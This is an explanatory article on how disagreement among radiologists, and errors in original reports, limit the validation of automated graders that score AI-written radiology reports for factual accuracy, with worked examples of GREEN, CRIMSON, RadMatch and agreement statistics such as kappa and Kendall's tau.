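# How much disagreement among human experts limits automated grading of factual accuracy

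## What is an automated grader of factual accuracy, and how is it checked?

An automated grader of factual accuracy is a program that judges how correct the statements in a text are. Researchers also call it a metric, or an LLM judge when it uses a large language model. Developers use graders because experts are slow and expensive, and a new AI model may need thousands of its texts checked. Researchers have studied this practice closely in radiology, where AI models draft the written reports that go with X-rays and scans, and graders score the drafts. To check a grader, researchers usually compare its scores with radiologists' judgments of the same reports.

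Suppose a chest X-ray shows a little fluid around the patient's left lung, called an effusion. The radiologist's report, known as the reference report, reads, "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax. Small left effusion." (A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung.) An AI model's draft, the candidate report, reads, "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax. No effusion." In the usual form of the task, which *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) sets out, the grader receives these two reports, but not the X-ray, and outputs a judgment of quality.

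### From two reports to a score

The oldest graders count shared words. One version of ROUGE, a measure from research on text summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The candidate above shares seven of its eight words with the nine-word reference and scores 0.82 out of 1, even though it denies the patient's only abnormality. A correct report worded differently ("Cardiac silhouette within normal limits, no collapsed lung, small amount of fluid on the left") would score 0.33. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, which helps with synonyms. But *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a software collection of radiology graders, still classes it among the measures that are insensitive to clinical correctness.

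Other graders extract findings from both texts and compare them. CheXbert assigns labels for 14 common chest conditions, and it would catch the error here because the reference has an effusion and the candidate does not. But it would also give full marks to a candidate that reported a *large right* effusion, since the label records neither side nor size. RadGraph keeps more detail by turning each report into a graph of findings, body parts and the relations between them, though mistakes in extraction carry over into the comparison. RadCliQ combines several of these scores, with weights fitted to radiologists' error counts.

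Most recent graders hand the comparison to a language model. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, built a grader of that name around a prompt with six kinds of error: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not contain, and a missing comparison. The model lists the errors of each kind, sorts them into clinically significant and insignificant, and counts the findings on which the reports match. The score is then

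GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors),

or 0 if nothing matches. Our candidate has two matched findings and one missed finding. If the model classes the missed effusion as significant, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If it classes the effusion as insignificant, the score is 1.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) scores the same error differently. Its grader ignores normal findings, because radiologists vary in how many they record, and weights each abnormal finding from 0 (expected or benign) to 1 (urgent). The effusion is the only abnormal finding in our reference, so a candidate that misses it scores 0, the same as a blank "all normal" template. If the model classes the effusion as expected for this patient, however, its weight is 0 and the candidate scores a perfect 1. With both graders, a single decision about clinical significance can therefore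 determine whether the candidate is rated flawless.

A language model can also check claims one at a time. RadFact splits both reports into single-finding phrases and tests whether the other report supports each one. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader of the same name that extracts findings, pairs them up and then grades each pair. Pairing stops a single contradiction from counting twice. If one report has "no pulmonary edema" and the other has "moderate pulmonary edema", RadMatch counts one error, where a cruder program might record one missed finding and one invented one. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested several graders that check claims this way on many kinds of scan and found that they tend to miscount omissions.

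*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) grades X-ray reports without a reference report. An image model estimates the probability *p* that each finding is present in the X-ray. Before weighting, a report scores *p* − 0.75 for asserting a finding, 0.25 − *p* for denying it, and zero for leaving it out. If *p* = 0.9 for an effusion, a report that asserts it scores 0.15 and one that says "no effusion" scores −0.65. Without a reference report, the score is only as good as the model's reading of the image.

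### Where human judgment comes in

A score of 0.67 looks like the output of a formula, but people have made decisions at three points along the way.

A radiologist reading the image decided that a gray area at the base of the left lung was fluid. A colleague might have called it scarring or considered it normal.

A person also wrote the reference report, and people leave out things they have seen. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows an X-ray with a visible pacemaker that the radiologist's report does not mention. That report describes a newly inserted catheter and calls the image otherwise unchanged, so the radiologist may well have noticed the pacemaker and seen no need to repeat it. The AI draft did mention the pacemaker, and a grader that compares only the two texts would count this true statement as a false finding. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that a claim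 their own grader labels "unsupported" may likewise be a real finding that the radiologist omitted. It is worse when the reference and the candidate both omit a finding because, as Schwartz and colleagues point out, comparing the texts then gives no evidence that anything is missing.

Finally, when researchers check a grader, other radiologists *mark the errors* in the candidate and decide which ones matter. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives two easy cases. Changing "No evidence of pneumothorax" to "Pneumothorax is present" is dangerous, while changing "No pleural effusion is seen" to "There is no definite pleural effusion" is harmless. A missed small effusion is harder to judge, because it might be trivial in a patient recovering from heart surgery and important in one with unexplained weight loss.

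ReXVal, the most common test for these graders, is a public set of 200 candidate chest X-ray reports. Six radiologists compared the text of each candidate with the text of a reference report and counted errors. ReXVal therefore measures only the marking of errors. If a reference report is wrong about its X-ray, the radiologists' agreement will not reveal the mistake, because all six compared the candidate with the same wrong text. Corbière and colleagues used the same design for their set of 300 candidate CT reports, with two radiologists comparing each candidate with its reference.

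Alongside their work on ReXVal, Ostmeier and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which they showed two radiologists a chest X-ray with two candidate reports and asked which report was better. The radiologists' choices depended on how they read the image as well as how they weighed the errors. The researchers then dropped the cases where the two radiologists disagreed, which made the remaining comparison cleaner but also easier. "Agrees with radiologists" can therefore mean quite different things, so it helps to know what the radiologists were shown.

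### Measuring agreement

When two readers sort reports into categories, the simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of reports that get the same label from both. It takes no account of luck. Two readers who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither of them opens the reports. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

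Suppose two readers each check 100 candidate reports and pass or fail every one.

| | Reader B passes | Reader B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A passes | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Reader A fails | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 92 of the 100 reports, but they would agree on almost as many by chance. Each reader passes 94% of reports, so by chance both would pass a report 88.36% of the time (0.94 × 0.94) and both would fail it 0.36% of the time (0.06 × 0.06). Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.9200 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.29.

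The gap arises because errors are rare. Chance alone would produce 88.7% agreement, so the readers' 92% is only 3.3 points above chance, out of a possible 11.3. In the table, at least one reader failed ten reports, but both readers failed only two of those. Overall agreement is still high because both readers passed the other 90. If errors had been common, with both readers passing 46 reports, both failing 46, and each alone failing 4 as before, agreement would still be 92% but kappa would be 0.84.

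*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives several such cases. In one pair of tables, agreement is 85% both times, but kappa is 0.70 when the two labels are about equally common and 0.32 when one of them is rare. The same effect appears in real gradings of AI reports. Mondal and colleagues had two radiologists assess 100 AI-generated reports and shortened versions of them. When the radiologists sorted the full reports by risk to the patient, they agreed on only 55%, with a kappa of 0.30. When they graded errors in summaries of the abnormal findings, they agreed on 79%, but kappa was 0.095 because most summaries had no errors. They always agreed on whether those summaries were safe, but kappa was undefined because both used a single label throughout, which makes the formula zero divided by zero.

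A low kappa does not prove that the readers were guessing. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the standard complaint that readers may pass most reports because they correctly see that most are fine, yet kappa gives them no credit for it. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.91 for the table above, while kappa is 0.29. When two respected statistics differ this much on the same 100 reports, neither should be reported alone. An older remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement separately for each label. Our two readers reach 96% agreement on passes and 33% on fails, and the 33% is more informative when the purpose of the task is to find errors.

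*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of readers and with missing ratings, and it can count small disagreements less heavily than large ones. It has the same problem when errors are rare, and for the table above it also comes to 0.29.

Error counts and quality scores are quantities rather than labels, so they need different measures of agreement. The *intraclass correlation* estimates the share of the variance in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the reports, rather than from differences between readers or random error. *Pearson's r* measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It does not reflect constant differences, so a reader who always counts two more errors than a colleague has an r of 1 with that colleague, even though their counts never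 match. Some versions of the intraclass correlation are lowered by such differences.

*Kendall's tau-b* compares only the order in which two raters rank the reports. It is the share of report pairs that the raters order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways, adjusted for ties. Without ties, a tau-b of 0.5 means that the raters agree on the order of three pairs in four.

Studies of graders mostly report r or tau-b because a grader's score between 0 and 1 and a radiologist's count of errors are on different scales. Bologna and colleagues note that an r of about 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5. On ReXVal, Baharoon and colleagues report tau values of 0.61 to 0.71 and r values of 0.71 to 0.84 for the same comparisons. Comparing one paper's r with another paper's tau can therefore make it look as if graders have improved when they may not have.

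The choice of reports to compare also matters. When Schwartz and colleagues pooled all the ReXVal reports, the radiologists' error counts correlated with report length at a tau-b of 0.546, so a program that measured only length would look like a passable grader. They therefore rank candidate reports only against others for the same X-ray, which is called a within-study comparison.

All of these statistics measure how well a grader matches the radiologists' marks, but those marks are themselves uncertain. On their CT reports, Corbière and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with one another at a tau-b of 0.69 when they counted all errors and only 0.40 when they counted the significant ones, the same distinction that decided the score for our missed effusion. Li and colleagues, who found weak correlations among the ReXVal readers, conclude that a high correlation with such readers is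 not enough to show that a grader is clinically reliable. That seems right, but the comparison still has some value. No grader could match marks that were pure noise, so a grader that does match them has detected something, though it may be something like report length rather than accuracy. A low correlation is just as hard to interpret, because even a perfect grader would fail to match marks on which the radiologists themselves differ. This limit on the best achievable score is called the noise ceiling, and it depends on how much the experts agree.

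## How often do radiologists disagree about an image, and how often is the original report wrong?

Agreement on a chest X-ray depends heavily on the finding. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries to interpret chest X-rays aloud, and extracted the findings from the transcripts. At least two people independently read each of 22,712 images. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two readers. The last column compares the new readings with the radiologist's original report for each image.

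| Finding | Kappa among new readers | Share of the original reports' findings that new readers also named |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.92 | 55.4% |
| Pleural effusion | 0.90 | 82.5% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.89 | 74.1% |
| Edema | 0.71 | 64.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.61 | 41.9% |
| Lung opacity | 0.44 | 70.9% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 37.4% |

A pneumothorax or an effusion looks fairly distinctive, but a radiologist has to infer pneumonia, an infection, from a shadow that could have other causes. Some of the disagreement is about wording. The lowest kappa, 0.23, was for "pleural other", a catch-all label for thickening, plaques and scarring of the lung's lining, which readers tend to name individually. Sharma and colleagues conclude that vague labels cause more disagreement than rare findings do.

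The order of the findings is probably more trustworthy than the exact values. In a test set of 300 images from the same collection, readers disagreed about pneumothorax 37.6% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.92. The test images may have been unusually difficult, or the rate may cover only images where someone mentioned a pneumothorax.

Specialists show a similar pattern. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, recruited 17 chest radiologists and had three of them review each of 1,000 X-rays. Kappa was 0.48 for airspace opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) and above 0.7 for nine other findings. The design probably raised these figures, because each radiologist was compared with a majority that included their own vote, and all three started from the same list of suggested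 findings.

Radiologists agree unanimously less often than these averages might suggest, especially when an abnormality is present. *CheXpert*, a public collection of chest X-rays, has a 500-image test set that five radiologists labeled independently. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), all five agreed that atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) was absent in 200 images and present in 32. They disagreed on the other 268.

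Young and Marrie (1994), in *Interobserver variability in the interpretation of chest roentgenograms*, collected X-rays from 15 consecutive patients with diagnosed pneumonia and used the majority view of three radiologists as the reference standard. The radiologist who had originally read the X-rays matched that majority on 13 of the 15 (87%). Staff physicians who were not radiologists matched it 72% of the time, and first-year medical students 59%. These percentages are rough because there were so few X-rays. Nearly everyone recognized dense opacities that filled a lobe or segment of the lung, but readers disagreed about patchy ones.

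Twenty years later, *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* found the same split in a study of 169 children treated for pneumonia. A second reading of each child's X-ray confirmed 47 of the 48 lobar opacities in the first reports, but only 22 of the 43 patchy ones.

### The same reader, months later

Readers also disagree with themselves. Researchers measure this by showing a reader the same images again after enough time has passed for them to forget their first answers.

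*Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays* reports how consistently three readers interpreted X-rays of children who lived with a tuberculosis patient. The readers' kappas with their own earlier readings were 0.86, 0.68 and 0.51. The least consistent reader had a higher kappa with a colleague (0.59) than with their own earlier readings, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. A program that perfectly copied this reader's first set of answers would have a kappa of only 0.51 against the second set.

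In *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung-screening CT dataset from Quebec, a radiologist marked nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer, on 51 scans and repeated the task at least four months later. Compared with the first reading, the radiologist added an average of 0.41 nodules per scan the second time and left out 0.12. A first-year resident, compared with the same first reading, added 0.14 per scan and left out 0.57. The radiologist's two readings therefore differed by 0.53 nodules per scan, about three-quarters of the 0.71 difference between the resident and the radiologist.

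Choosing a better reader therefore cannot remove all of the variation. A study that collects only one reading per image cannot show whether the same reader would have written something different on another day.

### Disagreement and error

The studies described so far did not establish who was right. Radiologists often settle that question by vote. According to Brady (2017), an interpretation is commonly defined as an error if it departs substantially from the consensus of the radiologist's peers, but there is often room for legitimate differences of opinion.

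In the study of children with pneumonia, the researchers treated the second reading as correct, so they counted six X-rays that the first report called normal as "false negatives" and 14 that it called abnormal as "false positives". Had they trusted the first reading instead, the same 20 disagreements would have counted as errors by the second reader. The children's outcomes don't show which reading was right either, because all six children with supposed false negatives received antibiotics anyway, and none developed complications.

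Establishing whether a report was wrong takes evidence from outside the image. Quekel (1999), in *Miss rate of lung cancer on the chest radiograph in clinical practice*, studied patients at a Dutch hospital whose lung cancer had been confirmed in tissue. In 259 of them the cancer appeared as a nodule on the chest X-ray, and radiologists had missed it in 49 (19%). The median delay was 472 days for missed cancers and 29 days for detected ones. Missed nodules were smaller than detected ones (a median of 16 mm, against 40 mm), and other structures overlapped them more often (71%, against 2%).

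A rib or blood vessel that hides a tumor from one radiologist will probably hide it from the next. If it does, both will report a clear lung, and their agreement will count as evidence of reliability even though both are wrong. Adding more radiologists would not help much if they all miss the same tumors.

A later study by Bradley found that the chest X-ray was negative for 376 of 2,129 patients with lung cancer, or 17.7%. This is close to Quekel's figure, but Quekel counted only cancers that were visible as nodules, while Bradley's count may include X-rays that were read correctly but did not show the tumor. The difference matters for grading because a grader could hardly fault an AI report for omitting a tumor that the image does not show.

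Mammogram readings can be checked against whether the patient had cancer, which gives an idea of how much radiologists differ in accuracy. OBG Management (2008) summarizes a study of 123 radiologists who interpreted 35,895 mammograms of women with a sign or symptom of breast cancer. The median radiologist detected 79% of the cancers, but individual detection rates ranged from 27% to 100%, and false-positive rates from 0 to 16%. Detection varied substantially even among radiologists with similar false-positive rates, so a greater readiness to raise an alarm doesn't fully explain the differences. However, each radiologist read mammograms from a different set of patients, so some of the most extreme rates may come from radiologists who saw few cancers.

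### How often the original report is wrong

Most graders of radiology reports treat one radiologist's signed report as correct. A few research groups have asked other radiologists to check such reports against the images, usually while evaluating AI-written reports.

In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), radiologists checked chest X-ray reports written by people and by Flamingo-CXR, a Google DeepMind system. Two radiologists checked each report against its X-ray, seeing one report at a time and not knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. They selected any passage they disagreed with, gave a reason, wrote a replacement and noted whether the error was clinically significant. They found, for example, that one original report had mistaken an effusion for thickening of the lung's lining, while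 the AI draft had correctly identified the effusion.

*Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the published version, gives results for patients outside intensive care. Both reports had a clinically significant error in 24.8% of cases, only the AI report in 22.8%, and only the human report in 14.0%. In total, 38.8% of the human reports and 47.6% of the AI reports had such an error. If the errors had been unrelated, both reports would have had one in about 18% of cases, rather than 24.8%. Some X-rays were therefore probably hard for both the radiologist and the AI, though a few strict raters could have the same effect.

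The 38.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of radiologists' error rate. In the 2023 version, which used a different count, only 8.1% of the original reports on abnormal X-rays from India had a clinically significant error. The raters in that version also saw only a frontal image, without the earlier scans or side views that the original radiologist could have used. If a report compared the X-ray with a previous one, the raters could not check the comparison and might mark it as an incorrect finding.

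In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger blind comparison on 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded the original report and five AI reports for each patient, in random order. They gave the original report the worst grade, an unacceptable and clinically significant miss, in 13.9% of their 1,434 ratings. Including misses they considered significant but understandable, the figure was 30.3%. AIRead, a commercial AI model, received the worst grade in 5.3% of ratings, and the other four models received it in 16.8% to 43.0%.

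Every patient also had a chest CT on the same day, so the researchers could check the reports against better evidence. The errors were mainly omissions. CT showed an effusion in 202 patients, but the original reports mentioned it in only 87 of them (43%). They mentioned 156 of 257 lung opacities (61%). Of the 276 patients without an effusion on CT, only seven had one reported.

Several things make these radiologists look worse than they were. CT shows small effusions that an X-ray cannot. The reports were very short, with a median of five words, so the radiologists may have seen findings they left out. For part of the study, senior radiologists were covering extra emergency shifts because of a doctors' strike. But some radiologists may have finished their reports after seeing the CT, which would have made the reports look more accurate.

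*A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter checklist called CLARITY. For each of 12 categories, such as the heart outline or pneumothorax, a radiologist decides whether the category is relevant to the patient and whether the report is correct, incorrect or missing the finding. A report is "admissible" only if every relevant category is correct. Two radiologists rated 97 original reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection from a Boston hospital, along with ten AI reports for each X-ray. They rated 30 of the 97 original reports (31%) inadmissible.

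The study's design and reporting make this result less certain. The paper does not mention blinding, and the radiologists saw the original text as a reference while grading the AI reports. It gives no measure of agreement between the two radiologists, so some of the 30 reports might have passed with a different reader. The 97 X-rays were those the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample.

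A cruder check produced a much higher figure. Wei and colleagues used language models to turn the original reports into lists of findings, which the chest radiologists then compared with the images. For 61.9% of the X-rays, most of the radiologists did not fully accept the list. But a language model may have misread the report, or the finding may not have fitted any of the 12 permitted labels, and even "agree mostly" counted as disagreement. The figure is a reason to be cautious about labels that programs extract from reports, but it is weak evidence of how often the reports themselves are wrong.

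*CheXthought* reports a similar discrepancy. The new readers agreed closely with one another about pneumothorax, yet they identified only 55% of the cases in the original reports. They may have missed small ones that the original radiologist had found with the help of an earlier scan, or the original reports may have been wrong. We can't tell which without CT or follow-up.

### What a wrong reference does to a score

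Suppose an X-ray shows a small left effusion, but the radiologist's report reads only, "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax." Two AI models each write a candidate report. Both repeat the two normal findings, but only one adds, "Small left effusion."

A grader that compares texts finds two matches in each candidate. The first candidate also reports an effusion that the reference omits, so the grader records a false finding. If the grader classes that error as significant, the GREEN formula gives this correct report 2/3, or 0.67, while the report that missed the effusion gets a perfect score of 1. The grader therefore ranks the two reports in the wrong order, even though it compared the texts as intended.

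In the Seoul data, AIRead correctly reported 138 of the 202 effusions seen on CT, while the original reports mentioned only 87. AIRead therefore found at least 51 that the original reports did not mention, even if it also found all 87 that they did. A grader using the original reports as references would count those 51 as invented, although AIRead raised only 22 real false alarms about effusions.

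A score based on comparing two reports does not reflect a finding that both omit. CT showed fluid around the heart in 59 of the patients, but neither the original reports nor AIRead mentioned it in any of them, so comparing the two texts would not reveal the omission. An X-ray is a poor test for this condition, so the omissions may be nobody's fault, but the score would be the same if the fluid had been obvious.

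These mistakes do not average out over a large test set. If radiologists at a hospital tend to leave out small effusions, an AI model that learns the same habit will score higher on those X-rays than a more thorough model. Preference tests suggest that this is not rare. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated reports by Google's MedGemma model as equal to or better than the originals for 49% of abnormal X-rays. When the AI report is better, changing it to match the original more closely would make it worse.

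Comparing reports with a reference text can still be useful when some of the references are faulty. Kontogeorgis and colleagues also ran automated graders on their 970 AI reports, using the original reports as references. GREEN's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the radiologists' verdicts, even though the radiologists had rejected almost a third of those references. CheXbert's scores had a correlation of −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both graders used the same references, so the quality of the grader also mattered.

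But the researchers averaged across the ten AI reports for each X-ray before calculating these correlations. The 0.70 therefore shows that GREEN's scores reflected which X-rays the AI handled well, but not whether they could identify the better of two reports on the same X-ray, which is the comparison that an omission in the reference distorts. ReXVal would not expose the problem either, because its radiologists saw only the texts and would also have had to count the small left effusion as a false finding.

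## How much do radiologists disagree about the errors in a report?

Radiologists who compare two reports agree fairly well on whether one leaves out or invents an important finding. They agree much less on how serious an error is. When they check a report against the image instead, they mostly disagree about which sentences are wrong.

A reader comparing two reports doesn't have to interpret the image, but must still decide whether different wording changes the meaning, how many errors it amounts to, and whether it could affect the patient. Readers who notice the same mismatch can therefore count or classify it differently. Suppose the reference is "Small left effusion" and the candidate is "Moderate bilateral effusions." One reader might count a single error of severity. Another might also count the right-sided effusion as a false finding, and a third might call it an error of location.

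### How ReXVal was built

For *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) picked 50 chest X-ray studies at random from the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. For each study, they took four candidate reports from the training portion rather than having an AI model write them. Each candidate was the report that scored highest against the study's reference report on one of four graders: BLEU (which counts shared word sequences), BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph.

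Six board-certified radiologists saw each reference with its four candidates in random order, without knowing where the candidates came from. For each candidate, each radiologist counted the clinically significant and insignificant errors in each of six categories, giving 12 counts. GREEN later used the same six categories.

These candidates are real reports on other X-rays rather than typical AI output, and each was chosen because it resembles the reference by at least one measure. Yu and colleagues wanted candidates close enough to the reference for radiologists to pinpoint the errors. They acknowledge that the set therefore favors relatively good reports and may not represent AI reports that differ greatly from the reference.

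The choice probably also lowers the correlations between readers. If most candidates contain one or two errors, a difference of one between two readers' counts is large compared with the real differences between reports. The same readers' counts would correlate better on a set that ranged from perfect to very poor reports.

### What the six readers agreed on

Li and colleagues calculated Pearson's r between the counts of each pair of the six readers and averaged the results. They did this separately for each category and for each grader's set of 50 candidates. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four averages.

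| Kind of error | Significant errors | Insignificant errors |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 0.32 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Missed finding | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| Wrong location | 0.23 to 0.42 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Wrong severity | 0.24 to 0.40 | −0.03 to 0.31 |
| Comparison absent from the reference | 0.12 to 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.00 |
| Missing comparison | 0.12 to 0.41 | −0.03 to 0.27 |

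Even the highest figure, 0.55 for significant false findings, means one reader's counts account for only about 30% of the variation in another's. Agreement on significant missed findings varied less across the four sets, and agreement on insignificant errors was poor in all of them.

This is partly because the errors are rare. If two readers each find one insignificant location error in 50 reports, r is 1 when they mark the same report and −0.02 when they mark different ones. Eight of the 24 averages for insignificant errors are slightly negative, which is what a few marks scattered over different reports would produce. In the candidates that BLEU selected, for example, the radiologists recorded about 0.03 insignificant location errors per report, or one or two per reader in the whole set. With so few marks, the correlation is a poor measure of the readers' skill.

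Different thresholds for "significant" lower the figures further. If one reader records a missed effusion as significant and another as insignificant, they disagree in both columns of the table, although both found the error.

Li and colleagues point out that the radiologists also gave no reasons for their counts. When one reader entered a 1 and another a 0, nobody can tell whether the second reader overlooked the error or saw it and thought it harmless. Matching counts are ambiguous too, since two readers who each counted one missed finding may have meant different findings.

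Corbière and colleagues cite a much higher agreement for the same six readers, a tau-b of 0.81 for total errors on ReXVal. They take this figure from the GREEN paper and treat it as the human benchmark. Readers should agree more on totals than on categories, because a total is the same whether a reader filed the right-sided effusion under location or false findings. Pooling all 200 candidates also raises agreement, since every reader tends to find more errors in longer reports.

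Even so, the gap is surprisingly large. A tau-b of 0.81 normally corresponds to an r above 0.9, and differences in how radiologists classified the errors probably couldn't hide that much agreement. The 0.81 may come from a different calculation, such as comparing each radiologist with the average of the others. Anyone using it as a benchmark should first find out which comparison produced it.

### When readers check a report against the image

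Readers in ReXVal worked from a reference text, but Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) gave their readers the X-ray in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*. They tested MAIRA-X, a report-writing model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, on 600 studies. For each study, two senior radiologists and one resident (a radiologist in training) reviewed the original report and the AI report without knowing which was which. They also saw the previous X-ray if there was one.

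The reviewers corrected each report by changing or deleting sentences or adding missing ones, and marked each error as critical or clinically insignificant. The researchers told them not to make stylistic changes. Together they flagged 671 sentence errors or omissions. In 553 of these cases (82%), only one of the three reviewers flagged the problem.

Suppose that all 671 flagged errors were real, and that each reviewer had the same chance of spotting any one of them, independently of the others. Then 82% of the flagged errors would have been found by just one reviewer if each reviewer spotted only about one real error in six. That rate seems too low for experienced radiologists, so in many cases the other two probably saw the same thing and did not consider it an error.

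The true agreement is lower still, because Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues counted two reviewers as agreeing if both changed the same sentence, or if both added something to the same report, whatever they wrote. In one case, an AI report placed the tip of a new catheter in the upper part of the superior vena cava, the large vein above the heart. One reviewer changed the location to a different vein, another wrote that the catheter looped into a vein in the neck, and the third changed nothing. The first two counted as agreeing. So did two reviewers of another report when one added a healed arm fracture and the other added that there was no free air under the diaphragm.

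The reviewers also gave each report an overall score: 1 for any critical error, 2 for insignificant errors only and 3 for no errors. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several raters rank the same items, averaged 0.44. Three raters who scored at random would have a W of about 0.33, though Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues call 0.44 moderate. If each W covers three reviewers, as the design suggests, 0.44 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.16 between two reviewers' rankings. As with the ReXVal categories, agreement was low partly because errors were rare. Reviewers found nothing to change in about four out of five reports.

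The radiologists also disagreed about critical errors. The three most senior ones looked again at every case that anyone had flagged as critical, and decided by majority. After this review, the share of original reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2%, and the share of AI reports fell from 4.7% to 3.1%.

Agreement about omissions depends on whether radiologists have a reference report. The ReXVal readers agreed about significant missed findings roughly as well as they agreed about anything, because they could check the candidate against a reference. Readers with only the image must decide for themselves what the report should contain. Almost any X-ray shows something that a report could mention, such as an old fracture or a calcified artery, and radiologists differ on what is worth including.

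### Deciding which errors matter

Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, asked eight readers to compare breast-imaging reports drafted by residents with the final versions by senior radiologists. For each of 100 pairs, the readers answered yes or no to three questions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 on whether the draft omitted or added an important finding, 0.60 on whether it misused or left out technical descriptions, and 0.57 on whether its overall assessment fitted the resident's own description.

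According to Verdone and colleagues, disagreement about technical descriptions came mostly from deciding whether a change was clinically significant or just stylistic. Some senior radiologists at their hospital gave the size and position of every cyst, while others wrote "benign cysts in both breasts." If the diagnosis and recommendation stay the same, no obvious fact would settle whether the shorter version contains an error.

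The same difficulty explains why the readers of Corbière and colleagues' CT reports agreed so much better on all errors than on significant ones. An AI model created the candidate reports by rewriting each original and inserting up to seven errors, all of which the researchers had planned as clinically significant. Two radiologists who did not know the plan then read each candidate. Across 600 readings they logged 1,582 errors, but judged that only 29% would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. Some of the logged errors may not have been planned, so the share of planned errors they judged significant may differ from 29%. Still, the researchers and the readers clearly had different ideas of what counts as significant.

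Radiologists who reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies showed a similar split. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors the program had counted, but of the 100 errors it had classed as significant, they left only 75 unchanged. The radiologists could see the program's decisions, which probably made them more likely to agree, so the 25 changes are stronger evidence than the agreement.

The two radiologists in the study by Mondal and colleagues also often disagreed about the risk to the patient. Choosing between immediate risk, long-term risk, both or none, they agreed on only 55 of 100 AI reports. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for labels that are close on a scale, was 0.45. The partial credit is hard to interpret here because the four labels don't form an obvious scale.

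The same two radiologists agreed much more on a more mechanical task. A language model had rearranged the reports into a fixed anatomical order, and the radiologists checked the order and whether the model had added or lost any findings. They agreed on 92% of reports, with a weighted kappa of 0.71. The 92% is partly due to errors being rare, but the radiologists also had a definite order to check against and did not have to predict what would happen to a patient.

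Judgments of risk also depend on rules that a study may not state. The first radiologist judged that 34 of the 100 reports posed no risk when counting mistakes about tubes, catheters and other devices, and 50 when ignoring them. Two readers who agreed on every finding could therefore disagree about the risk of 16 reports if only one of them counted device mistakes.

The studies also define significance differently. Corbière and colleagues call an error significant if it would change treatment or follow-up. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues call an error critical if the patient's doctor needs to know about it and it could endanger the patient or lead to mistakes in care. A grader tuned to one definition will look too strict or too lenient under the other, even if it finds the same errors.

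### Ratings of overall quality

Some studies ask readers to rate quality instead of listing errors. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* for the impression, the short summary at the end of a report. Clinicians used three-point scales to rate three impressions for each of 200 CT reports of cancer patients: one by the original radiologist, one by an AI model trained on the hospital's own reports, and one by a general-purpose language model.

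Agreement among three independent radiologists, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for conciseness (0.67), followed by completeness (0.30), likelihood of harm (0.05) and correctness (0.03). The lowest alpha overall, −0.09, was for three oncologists' ratings of clinical usefulness.

The independent radiologists gave nearly every impression top marks for correctness, with average scores of 2.80, 2.85 and 2.88 out of 3 for the three kinds of impression. That left little real difference for them to agree about, so their low agreement doesn't show that radiologists cannot tell whether an impression is correct. Agreement on conciseness was high because the general-purpose model's impressions were obviously too long. They averaged 75 words, against 41 for those written by radiologists and 34 for the other model's, and their average conciseness score was 1.36, against 2.72 and 2.80.

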